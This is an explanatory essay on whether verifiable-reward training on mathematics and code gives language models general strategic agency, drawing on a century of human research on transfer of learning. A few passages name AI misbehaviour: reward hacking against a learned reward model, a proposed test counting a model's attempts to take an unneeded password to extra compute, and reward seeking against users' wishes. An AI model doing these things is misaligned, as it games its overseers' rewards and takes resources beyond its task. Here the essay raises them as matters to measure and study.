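# Does training on mathematics and code produce general strategic agency?

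## What the question means and what would count as an answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. Most of the problems are in mathematics, where the program can compare a number with the known solution, or in programming, where it can run the code to test whether it works. Models trained heavily this way have become very good at both subjects. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians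 confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the day after the announcement. Models also write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

People disagree about what else a model gains from training on mathematics and code. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof is the beginning of superintelligence. Some expect a model that learns to solve hard, checkable problems to pick up general habits of planning and self-correction, and to use them in business or diplomacy as readily as in algebra. Others expect the model to get better at checkable problems and closely related ones, but to stay about the same at everything else. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of what the training does to a model and a clearer idea of what "everything else" includes.

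### How verifiable-reward training works

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained further for particular uses. Developers then commonly apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that good examples are hard to get in quantity. Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage because it needs only a way to score the model's own answers.

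For several years, the scores used as rewards came from a second model, trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. This allowed reward hacking, in which training finds answers that the second model overrates. *G3PO* (2026) attributes developers' move to checkable problems partly to reward hacking and partly to the fact that correctness in mathematics is unambiguous. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives examples of checkers, including answer-matchers, sets of software tests and theorem provers.

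DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the whole procedure for a model called R1-Zero. One round goes like this:

1. The model receives a question, inside a short template that tells it to reason first and then answer.
2. It writes 16 separate answers. Chance plays a part in the choice of each token, so the answers differ.
3. A program checks each one. In mathematics it compares the final result, which the model has to put in a fixed place such as a box. In programming it runs the code on test cases. Correctness earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
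4. Each answer gets a score relative to the rest of its group.
5. An update to the model raises the probability of the tokens in the answers that beat the group average, and lowers it for the others. Two brakes keep any single update small and stop the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 such updates with 32 questions in each, which comes to about 5.3 million answers.

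The relative score in step 4 is the advantage. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, defined it as follows:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

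If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes this limitation, and the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups. So the method works on problems that the model already solves some of the time, and it may mostly be elicitation, which means making a model use an ability it already had. Shao and colleagues found a sign of this in their own model. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer across many attempts correct more often, but it did not raise the share of problems that the model solved at least once. Whether the training ever adds new reasoning ability is still in dispute, according to *G3PO*.

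The checker also scores only the final result. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so even a pointless detour is rewarded if the result is right. Training therefore strengthens habits that appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, even though nobody intended it to. As R1-Zero trained, its answers grew longer, it checked earlier steps and tried alternatives more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. If practice on mathematics does build general habits, this unintended reinforcement is the most likely mechanism.

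Training on mathematics and code varies widely in how much it resembles acting in the world. Zhang and colleagues distinguish training in which the model gives one response to one prompt from training in which it acts, sees part of what has changed, and acts again. A mathematics problem usually belongs to the first type, however long the derivation. A programming agent that edits files, runs tests and reads the error messages is doing something closer to ordinary work, so one might expect more of what it learns to carry over to other tasks. Learning from this kind of training is also harder, because a single reward at the end of a long job gives little information about which actions led to it.

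### The parts of strategic agency

Strategic agency means pursuing goals over many steps by planning ahead, anticipating other agents and choosing means, in settings the model was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues divide the abilities of AI agents mainly into planning, tool use, memory, reasoning, self-improvement and perception. The list is sensible for building an agent, but it has no separate entry for deciding what is worth doing, or for wanting anything. A division into five parts that includes both is easier to test against the two expectations.

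Planning depth is the number of moves a model can work out before it acts. Researchers can measure it with puzzles of adjustable length. For example, they can give the model sliding-block puzzles with unfamiliar rules, increase the number of moves in the shortest solution from four to eight to sixteen, and record where the model stops solving them.

One way to test reasoning about other agents is an old game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. A model has probably read about the game and can recite the textbook answer, zero, which is a poor choice against most real people. The test is therefore whether the model changes its number when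 the description of its opponents changes.

Persistence over long tasks differs from planning depth because each step may be easy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A suitable test is a long routine job, such as keeping a simulated shop in stock for a year despite a few failed deliveries. The results would show whether the model handles the eleventh month as well as the first.

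Judging which goal or project to pursue is probably the skill furthest from verifiable-reward training, where someone else has always picked the problem and made sure its answer can be checked. Testers could measure this skill by giving the model a fixed budget and twenty research proposals whose results they know and the model does not, then comparing its choices with the results.

The remaining part is motive, meaning the pursuit of goals that nobody assigned. To test for it, the tester gives the model an ordinary task and leaves within its reach something that is useful in general but useless for that task, such as the password to a larger computing budget. The tester then counts the model's attempts to take it, before and after training. Counting successes would mix motive up with skill, since a model that tries every time and fails would look safer than one that tries once in a hundred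 runs and succeeds. An obvious candidate for a motive that verifiable-reward training might create is reward seeking, which means acting to obtain whatever the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else.

A model could improve on any one of these without improving on the other four. For example, if we found that mathematics training helps a model plan further ahead in puzzles, we still wouldn't know whether the model had become better at choosing projects or more inclined to grab resources.

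### Near and far transfer

Psychologists use the word "transfer" for learning on one task that carries over to another, and they have argued for more than a century about how far it extends. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained one, while far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little visible content with it. If a model practised algebra, getting better at geometry problems would be near transfer and getting better at negotiating a price would be far transfer. Far transfer is the better evidence of a general gain. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* explains that a learner may improve on a near task just by reusing a strategy from training, whereas a far task has no obvious shared strategy to reuse.

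Tasks can be far apart in several ways at once, which makes "near" and "far" imprecise descriptions of transfer. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed this imprecision for the lack of progress in the debate over transfer, since researchers were comparing results that had little in common. They proposed nine dimensions for describing transfer, separating those that cover what a learner transfers from those that cover how far the context has changed.

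Three of the nine concern what transfers. The learned skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The change in performance may be in speed, accuracy or approach, so a model could start writing plans before it acts and still do no better. The new task may also make heavier or lighter demands on memory. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, breaks the process into recognising that some piece of knowledge is relevant, recalling it and applying it. A test that instructs the model to treat a negotiation as a game tree doesn't measure whether the model can recognise that game trees are relevant.

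The other six describe the context. Some of them mean much less for a language model than for a person:

| Context | A small change for a student | A large change for a student | For a model that trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Algebra to geometry | Algebra to law | Much the same |
| Physical context | The same classroom | Classroom to building site | No real counterpart |
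| Temporal context | Later the same day | Years later | Small, unless further training intervenes |
| Functional context | One exam to another | Exam to household budget | From a problem with a marked answer to a job with an open purpose |
| Social context | Working alone both times | Working alone, then in a team | From solving alone to dealing with rivals and partners |
| Modality | Written both times | Written, then by hand | From text to images or actions |

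Moving from competition mathematics to running a company changes the knowledge domain, the function and the social setting all at once. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarises Barnett and Ceci's view that transfer is most likely when the learner goes from a deep principle to a specific task, the two tasks have similar requirements, and using the old procedure demands little of memory. Mathematics and business seem to have quite different requirements. Barnett and Ceci also concluded that it is a mistake to give far transfer a single effect size. The same applies to models, so no single number can answer whether training on mathematics transfers. Researchers have not since agreed on a common measure of transfer distance. In *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) complain that "context" still means a physical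 room in one field and a set of task rules in another.

### Effect sizes and comparison groups

An effect size puts results from different tests on one scale. The usual version, g, is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If a trained group averages 54 points, an untrained group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 66% of the untrained group. On a test with a standard deviation of 40, the same four points would give a g of only 0.1, and the average trained person would do better than about 54% of the untrained group.

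A measured training effect is only as reliable as the comparison behind it. People do better on a test when they have taken it before, when they expect to do better, or when a teacher has been paying them attention. The pupils who sign up for a course may also be the stronger ones. Random assignment deals with this difference between pupils. To account for the other influences, researchers use an active control group, which gets a different activity of similar length and appeal. In *Far-Transfer Effects of Strategy-Based Working Memory Training*, children who learned to remember items by category did no better at a problem-solving task than children who practised rehearsal. If the comparison group had done nothing, any benefit of simply taking part in training could have been mistaken for a benefit of using categories.

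LaFollette and colleagues combined several of these precautions in a computer game with 241 players. They randomly assigned each player to train on a version with stable rules or one where the meaning of colours and sizes kept changing. They also randomly assigned players to go through either a stressful procedure or a neutral version of it before each round. After five rounds, half the players switched to the other version of the game. Players who trained with stable rules were more efficient during training, but switching to the changing rules disrupted their play. Mathematics has unusually stable rules, unlike markets, so the result gives some reason to be cautious about assuming that skills transfer from mathematics to markets. However, the study tested people rather than AI models, and the game was fairly simple.

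Experiments on language models need comparison groups as much as experiments on people do. Shao and colleagues trained a small model on a large quantity of program code and then on mathematical text, and its score on a set of school-level word problems rose from 2.9% to 21.9%. A second copy, trained on the same quantity of general text instead of code and then on the same mathematics, reached 19.1%. The code therefore accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 19-point gain, which a before-and-after comparison alone could not have shown.

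To show convincingly that transfer occurs, an experiment would need to train two models from the same base, one only on checkable problems and the other on an equal amount of something different, and find a gap between them on a task outside mathematics and code. For a yes on motive, the gap would have to appear in what the models attempt. R1-Zero meets part of this standard because it was trained from a base model with verifiable rewards, without fine-tuning first. Its average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its performance in writing and open-ended questions stayed limited, which DeepSeek-AI attributed to the narrow focus of the training. The company then built the full R1 model with further stages, including fine-tuning on other kinds of text and rewards for helpfulness. If R1 turned out to be a shrewd negotiator, that alone would therefore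 not show whether the mathematics was responsible.

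## Latin and geometry as training for the mind

People argued about this kind of training long before computers. In the nineteenth century, most writers on education accepted the doctrine of formal discipline, which treats the mind as a set of general faculties such as reasoning, memory and attention. According to the doctrine, hard study strengthens a faculty roughly as exercise strengthens a muscle, and the stronger faculty works better on any material. A pupil could forget every Latin verb and still keep the main benefit of learning them. Bennett (1907), in *Formal Discipline*, traced the idea partly to philosophy and partly to naive observation of everyday life.

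The philosopher John Locke wanted everyone with the time to learn mathematics, "not so much to make them mathematicians as to make them reasonable creatures". *Advanced Mathematics and Deductive Reasoning Skills* (Attridge, 2013), which tested the doctrine that such study trains the mind on modern students, quotes a 2004 report to the UK government that made much the same case. In 1903 Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, collected statements of the doctrine from some fifty books on psychology and teaching. One writer held that whatever strengthens one faculty indirectly strengthens the others. Another thought that people drilled in mathematics are better at picking the easiest or most direct way to a goal, which is very nearly the claim that training on mathematics improves planning. The doctrine's defenders also expected arithmetic to shape children's motives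 by giving them a taste for truth.

Thorndike believed that ordinary vocabulary had misled these writers. We use the word "attention" for both spotting spelling mistakes and following a sermon, but that doesn't show that both depend on a single ability.

### Judging areas and learning by heart

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the doctrine on tasks so similar that it ought to have had an easy time. They showed people pieces of paper cut into various shapes and asked for the area of each in square centimetres. Each person then practised on rectangles of one shape, guessing an area and checking the true figure after every guess, over one to two thousand trials. Afterwards they took the first test again, with no feedback. These are the average errors of the six people, in square centimetres:

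| Person | Practised shape, before | Practised shape, after | Other shapes, before | Other shapes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 9.0 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 11.1 |
| Be. | 21.9 | 6.4 | 28.0 | 5.2 |
| Br. | 24.2 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 18.7 |
| J. W. | 7.7 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 21.0 |
| W. | 11.6 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| E. B. | 9.8 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.2 | 17.8 | 14.0 |

By the end of practice, with feedback after each guess, the average error was only about 2 square centimetres. Without feedback, the error on rectangles of the practised shape was 7.2, about half what it had been before training. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, the error fell by only about a fifth. Nearly all of that improvement came from Be., who had noticed a habit of erring in one direction and learned to correct for it. The other five averaged 15.7 on these shapes both before and after training,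 and two of them got worse.

The study had only six people and no comparison group, though the lack of a comparison group would tend to exaggerate transfer rather than hide it.

Even within the practised shape, accuracy varied between nearly equal areas. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. That person had judged each area only ten times, so this difference could be luck. But Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that in four of the six sets of results, the jumps were too large and too frequent to be due to chance. They concluded that "judging areas" is a name for many separate abilities, each tied to particular sizes and shapes.

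A larger experiment on memory, with a proper comparison group, had similar results. In 1911 W. G. Sleight divided 84 schoolgirls, aged about twelve, into four groups. Three groups spent 12 hours over six weeks memorising poetry, arithmetical tables or the gist of prose passages, while the fourth had no training. All four took ten memory tests at the beginning, middle and end. Practice with the tests raised scores by 52 points on average. The training added only 9 points for poetry, 5 for tables and 10 for prose. On the test of remembering the gist of prose, the girls who had practised that task beat the untrained girls by 31 points, but those who had practised poetry scored 22 points below the untrained girls.

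Geometry did somewhat better. In 1916 Harold Rugg tested 326 engineering students before and after a semester of descriptive geometry, which teaches students to represent solid objects on flat paper. They improved more than 78 students in other colleges at problems that required picturing and rotating objects, including some problems with little geometry in them. But their gains were about four times as large on geometrical tests as on non-geometrical ones, and a third of the students showed no transfer.

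Two small studies came closer to testing motive because they measured neatness, which depends at least partly on whether a pupil cares about it. Squire found in 1905 that pupils who became neater in arithmetic papers did not become neater in language or spelling. In 1908 Ruediger had teachers present neatness as an ideal while teaching one subject, and pupils seemed to become somewhat neater in other subjects too. A habit may therefore transfer better when the learner adopts it as a general aim. The evidence is weak, and neatness in schoolwork is very different from seeking power or resources.

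### What thousands of pupils gained in a year

Thorndike's *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924) addressed a possible objection from defenders of formal discipline, that a few weeks of guessing areas is nothing like years of Latin. About 8,500 pupils in ordinary schools took an intelligence test, followed their usual courses for a year and took a test again. Thorndike then compared pupils whose courses differed in part. If one group took English, history, geometry and Latin, and another took bookkeeping instead of Latin, the difference between their gains estimated the value of Latin relative to bookkeeping. In 1927 he and his colleagues published a follow-up with another 5,000 pupils.

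The figures below are in points on the test. They compare subjects with one another, so a negative figure means a smaller gain than usual, not that pupils got worse.

| Subjects | 1922–23 | 1925–26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, trigonometry | +2.33 | +3.64 | +2.99 |
| Civics, economics, psychology, sociology | +0.27 | +5.50 | +2.89 |
| Chemistry, physics, general science | +2.64 | +2.77 | +2.71 |
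| Arithmetic, bookkeeping | +2.92 | +2.28 | +2.60 |
| Physical training | +0.66 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Latin, French | +1.64 | −0.07 | +0.79 |
| Cooking, sewing, stenography | −0.47 | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| Biology, agriculture and related subjects | −0.90 | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| Dramatic art | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

Mathematics came first on average, which gives its defenders some support, but it was only about two points ahead of physical training. Latin and French together did no better than physical training. The results also varied between the two years by as much as they did between subjects. Civics and related subjects, for example, rose from near the middle of the table to the top. Mathematics may also have led partly because the test included arithmetic.

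The results for individual branches of mathematics are less clear. According to Attridge's summary, the 1924 study found the largest gains for French, chemistry and trigonometry, and gains barely above zero for arithmetic, geometry and algebra. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where arithmetic and bookkeeping have the highest first-year figure. Both the summary and the table show only a slight advantage for any subject.

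Initial ability mattered far more than the choice of subjects. The pupils who scored highest at the start also gained the most during the year, whatever they studied. Thorndike imagined a psychologist from Mars who had never heard of mental discipline and wanted to know what caused the gains. He thought this psychologist would be sure of only one cause, the intellect pupils already had, and might dismiss their choice of subjects as unimportant.

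This explains how Latin had come to look so powerful. Suppose that able pupils gain 15 points a year and weaker pupils gain 5, regardless of what they take. If able pupils make up 80% of the Latin class and 30% of the cooking class, the Latin class will gain 13 points on average and the cooking class 8. Latin will seem to add 5 points more than cooking, although the choice of course made no difference. Testing pupils before and after the course doesn't correct this error, because able pupils improve faster as well as starting higher. The comparison has to be between pupils who started at the same level. Thorndike remarked that Greek and Latin had seemed to produce good thinking when good thinkers studied them, and that physics and trigonometry seemed to do so once good thinkers took those subjects instead.

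The choice of test could also make Latin look more beneficial than it was. In 1914 Perkins compared pupils whose Latin lessons emphasised the origins of English words with pupils learning a modern language. On tests of English vocabulary and spelling, the Latin pupils averaged 61% and the others 32%. But the words in the tests included "benevolence", "valedictory" and "impediment", all of which come from Latin, and Perkins had not measured what either group knew beforehand. The lessons may well have taught useful vocabulary without strengthening any general faculty.

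Thorndike did not randomly assign pupils to subjects, so his comparisons could not remove every difference between them. A year may also be too short for a general habit to form. Even so, he should have seen a strong effect of mathematics or Latin on general reasoning among more than 13,000 pupils, and he found none.

### Identical elements and the underwater target

Thorndike's alternative was the theory of identical elements, which holds that improving one mental function changes another only by changing the elements they share. Practice at addition improves multiplication because multiplying long numbers involves adding. By "elements" Thorndike meant mental processes that rely on the same brain activity. Nobody could observe that activity, so he judged by inspection what two tasks had in common.

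The theory is broader than it sounds, because Thorndike counted ideas about method and general principles among the elements. A pupil who learns in geometry to ask "Have I solved a problem like this before?" may ask it about any problem. The subject Be. improved on unfamiliar shapes by carrying over one such idea. The theory does rule out a benefit from effort alone, without a particular idea or habit that carries over.

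In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd reported an experiment that seemed to many people to refute the theory. He and a colleague, Scholckow, had two groups of boys throw darts at a target under water. One group first learned the principle of refraction: light bends as it leaves the water, so the target appears to be somewhere it isn't. With the target 12 inches down, the groups were equally slow to learn. When the experimenters moved it to 4 inches, the boys who knew the principle soon pulled ahead.

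The change of depth mattered because refraction shifts the apparent position of a deeper target more. To someone looking almost straight down, an object in water seems to lie at about three-quarters of its true depth, so a target at 12 inches appears 3 inches too shallow and a target at 4 inches appears only 1 inch too shallow. Knowing the principle gave a boy a reason to reduce his correction in shallow water, where a boy who had simply got used to the larger correction would overdo it.

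Both groups had practised the same throws at the same target, so shared movements cannot explain the difference. Thorndike's theory can explain it if a principle counts as an element, because the boys taught the principle had one more element to use at the second depth. But the theory can fit almost any result if the experimenter chooses the elements afterwards. Judd's brief account also gave no scores. Hendrickson and Schroeder repeated the experiment with air guns in 1941 and found a modest advantage for boys who had learned the theory of refraction.

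In 1927 Judd wrote that it is equally wrong to believe that mathematics or Latin will train general reasoning and to believe that all training is specific. He thought that transfer depends on whether teachers lead pupils to generalise, whatever the subject. He differed from Thorndike mostly in emphasising how people learn, which Thorndike's comparison of school subjects could not measure.

### Counting the shared rules

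To make a real prediction, the theory needed a way to list the elements before seeing the result. Mark Singley and John Anderson supplied one in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). They described a skill as a set of production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action: if the goal is such-and-such and the situation is so-and-so, do this. In its simplest form, their prediction is a fraction:

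predicted transfer = rules the learner already has / rules the new task needs

They tested the idea on text editors, with typists who had never used one. Two of the programs were line editors, in which the user types a command to change a line. The third was a screen editor, in which the user moves a cursor to the text and changes it directly. A simplified count for one job, correcting a single word from a marked-up manuscript, goes like this:

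| Rule | Line editor A | Line editor B | Screen editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a correction remains, take up the next one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If taking up a correction, first find the place, then change the text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If only one word is wrong, change only that word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If the change is made, check it against the manuscript | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To find the place, search for some text from the line | Yes | Yes | No |
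| Put the search text between slashes | Yes | No | No |
| Put the search text between quotation marks | No | Yes | No |
| To change the word, type a command giving the old and new words | Yes | Yes | No |
| To find the place, move the cursor to the word | No | No | Yes |
| To remove the word, press the delete-word keys | No | No | Yes |
| To add the new word, type it at the cursor | No | No | Yes |

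Each editor needs seven rules. Someone who knows line editor A already has six of the seven for line editor B, so the predicted transfer is about 86%. The same person has four of the seven for the screen editor, so the predicted transfer is about 57%. Singley and Anderson's typists fit this pattern, with very high transfer between the two line editors and moderate transfer from line editors to the screen editor. The line and screen editors shared almost no keystrokes. The typists mostly carried over planning, such as breaking the job into parts and finding the place before making the change.

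The same method also explains Judd's experiment. The rule "aim three inches off" works at only one depth, while "reduce the correction when the water is shallower" works at both. The number of rules counted still depends on how finely the researcher divides a skill, but Singley and Anderson limited this freedom by writing rules that a computer could run, so the program would fail at the task if a step were missing.

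They also found that knowledge can be tied to the use it was practised for. In related experiments with the programming language Lisp, practice at working out what code would do helped little with writing code, even though both tasks draw on the same facts about the language. The rules for using those facts have different conditions and actions in each task.

The method predicts a little transfer from mathematics to business. A mathematician who takes over a shop brings rules for dividing a goal into parts and checking each result, but has to learn nearly everything about customers, suppliers and rivals. The benefit could be larger than the raw fraction suggests if the shop keeps failing for lack of checking. It would be close to zero if the mathematician had learned to check only algebra and didn't recognise an unpaid invoice as something to check.

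## Chess lessons and working-memory training

A chess player has to look several moves ahead and work out what the opponent will do, and every game ends in a clear result. Chess therefore resembles strategic agency more than Latin or geometry does. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled earlier comparisons and found that chess players scored half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of cognitive ability. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average player scores higher than about 69% of non-players. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones.

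As with Latin, this correlation may exist because able people are more likely to take up chess and keep at it, and not because chess makes them cleverer. Sala and Gobet favour this explanation, partly because research on expertise has found that chess masters rely heavily on recognising tens of thousands of typical arrangements of pieces. Recognising these arrangements doesn't help with an unrelated task such as a chemistry exam.

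Sala and Gobet also pooled experiments in which researchers taught chess to some children and young adolescents but not to others. They did the same for music lessons and for exercises meant to improve working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. The outcomes were performance in school subjects and general mental abilities. The figures below are effect sizes in standard deviations.

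| Training | All experiments | Passive control groups | Active control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Not reported separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Chess has the largest effect in the first column, and its effect on mathematics was larger still, at 0.38. But only one chess experiment had an active control group, and it found a small effect. Music and working-memory training each have dozens of comparisons with active controls and dozens without, and most of their benefit disappears when the control children also get a new and interesting activity. The estimates with active controls are too imprecise to rule out a benefit of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

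### Chess in a hundred English schools

A larger and stricter test of chess lessons took place in England in the school year 2013–14, when a charity called Chess in Schools and Communities taught chess to nine- and ten-year-olds during the school day. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* reports that the trial covered 100 schools and 4,009 pupils, and that the organisers expected chess to replace subjects such as music or PE. John Jerrim of the Institute of Education in London and his colleagues evaluated the lessons. The trial's entry in ISRCTN, a public register of trials, shows that schools were assigned at random, so all the pupils in a school were in the same group.

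Jerrim and his colleagues used the national tests that children in England take at the end of primary school to measure the effect of the chess lessons. The pupils sat these tests in 2015, a year after the lessons had ended. *Chess in Schools*, their report on the trial, found no evidence that chess had improved results in mathematics, reading or science.

Supporters of school chess had some reasonable objections. *School Chess Fails PR Test*, an article on Chess.com, points out that the pupils had only about 30 hours of chess, which is very little for changing exam results a year later. It also questions how consistent the teaching was. The trial tested a course that an ordinary school could realistically run, and did not measure the effect of several years of serious play.

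A small benefit could also have gone unnoticed. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) covers 141 large trials of school programmes in Britain and the United States. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and the average confidence interval was 0.30 wide, or about 0.15 on either side of the estimate. A trial that precise could easily miss an effect of 0.06 but would very probably detect one of 0.38, the figure for mathematics in the earlier chess experiments.

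Planning ahead and anticipating an opponent are also more obvious skills for chess to improve than mathematics, because they are closer to the game. Economists have studied them by having chess masters play laboratory games for money.

### Practising memory to raise intelligence

Working-memory training is a more direct attempt to improve a general ability. Solving an unfamiliar problem requires keeping several facts in mind at once, so a better working memory might help with almost any problem. In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and three colleagues reported that working-memory training improved people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

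The volunteers practised a task called the dual n-back. Every few seconds a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. The player has to respond whenever the position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the second K is a match. The program raises n as the player improves, so the task stays difficult.

The volunteers trained for 8 to 19 days. Afterwards, they had improved more than an untrained group on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and those who had trained longer gained more. In the test, they had to find the rule behind a pattern of shapes. This has little visible content in common with remembering letters and positions, so the result looked like far transfer.

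Jaeggi's comparison group had only taken the tests twice. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues reported a stricter experiment, in which one group practised the dual n-back for 20 sessions, an active control group searched for targets on a screen for 20 sessions, and a third group did no training. Both trained groups became much better at their own task, but the n-back group showed no benefit on any of the tests of intelligence, working memory or mental speed.

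*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes a similar experiment, in which the active control group practised keeping track of moving objects. Six months later, both groups were still good at what they had practised, but neither had improved more than untrained people on the other tests. Thorndike's theory of identical elements predicts this result if n-back training mostly teaches people to do that one task.

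### Pooling the experiments on training

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, give a general reason to distrust early successes in this field. The experiments are small, with a median of about 20 people per group. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations, or more than 13 IQ points. A few weeks of practice is very unlikely to produce an effect that large. Researchers would need around 175 people per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and almost nobody has recruited that many.

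Small experiments can produce large effects by luck, and journals are more likely to publish those than the disappointing ones. Researchers can look for this publication bias by checking whether smaller experiments report larger effects. Suppose that published experiments with a standard error of 0.3 average an effect of 0.40, while larger ones with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.15. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.025 at a standard error of zero, which is the estimate for an experiment so large that luck would play no part in it. Sala and colleagues mostly used versions of this method.

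They applied it to a second-order meta-analysis, which combines whole meta-analyses rather than single experiments. The method estimates how much of the difference between, say, music lessons for children and video games for adults is real and how much is sampling error. They built three models:

- The first covered 99 samples of people and asked whether working-memory training improves performance on other memory tasks.
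- The second covered 119 samples and asked whether the same training improves abilities such as reasoning, language and mental speed.
- The third added chess, music, video games and "exergames", which combine physical exercise with mental tasks, for a total of 233 samples.

In the first model, the average near-transfer effect was 0.30, and it was still 0.19 when Sala and colleagues used only active control groups and corrected for publication bias. Children without learning disabilities gained more than adults. Sala and colleagues think the higher scores on memory tasks more likely came from learning strategies that work on similar tasks than from better memory.

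Far transfer from working-memory training started at 0.12 in the second model. It fell to 0.03 with active control groups only, and to 0.01 after the correction for publication bias as well. The other kinds of training did no better:

| Training and learners | All experiments | Active control groups only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
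| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
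| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The estimated effect of chess lessons had dropped from 0.34 to 0.13 before any correction. Sala and colleagues had excluded 18 of the 24 studies in an earlier chess meta-analysis, mostly because the pupils had chosen to take part, had not been tested beforehand, or were assessed by questionnaire. They kept the other six and added three new ones. Only three of these nine studies had active control groups.

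The last column makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. Different corrections for publication bias often gave different estimates, and when the main test showed no clear sign of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero. This rule pushes the results towards zero and towards one another, so it probably contributed to their finding that the kinds of training do not differ at all. The middle column is more informative because it doesn't depend on this rule. Its effects are still very small, ranging from −0.03 to 0.10.

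Sala and colleagues concluded that the lack of generalisation from training is "an invariant of human cognition". That conclusion is too broad, because they studied games, music and memory exercises, measured the effects immediately after training, and did not include courses that teach people how to reason, where far transfer is more likely. But the evidence does count against the idea that demanding mental activity strengthens the mind in general, which is a modern form of the old doctrine of formal discipline.

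### Music as a possible exception

Music lessons are the most plausible exception. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) re-examined the data from Sala and Gobet's later meta-analysis, which covered 54 studies of music training and almost 7,000 children. Sala and Gobet had found an overall effect of 0.18, but only 0.06 in studies with active control groups, and had concluded that music lessons do not improve other abilities.

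Bigand and Tillmann noticed that in several studies, the children in the active control group had practised the skill that the researchers later tested. For example, one group learned music while the other did exercises with speech sounds, and then both took a test on speech sounds. Music would look useful in such a study only if its far transfer exceeded the other group's near transfer.

Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons of this kind, then the studies that had not tested the children before the lessons, then seven outliers. The effect of music rose to 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.33, and the difference between active and passive control groups was no longer statistically significant. They also disputed Sala and Gobet's finding that the benefit vanished when researchers assigned children to groups at random. That finding came from an analysis that had dropped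 five outliers, although the same program flagged nine. With all nine removed, random assignment made no significant difference.

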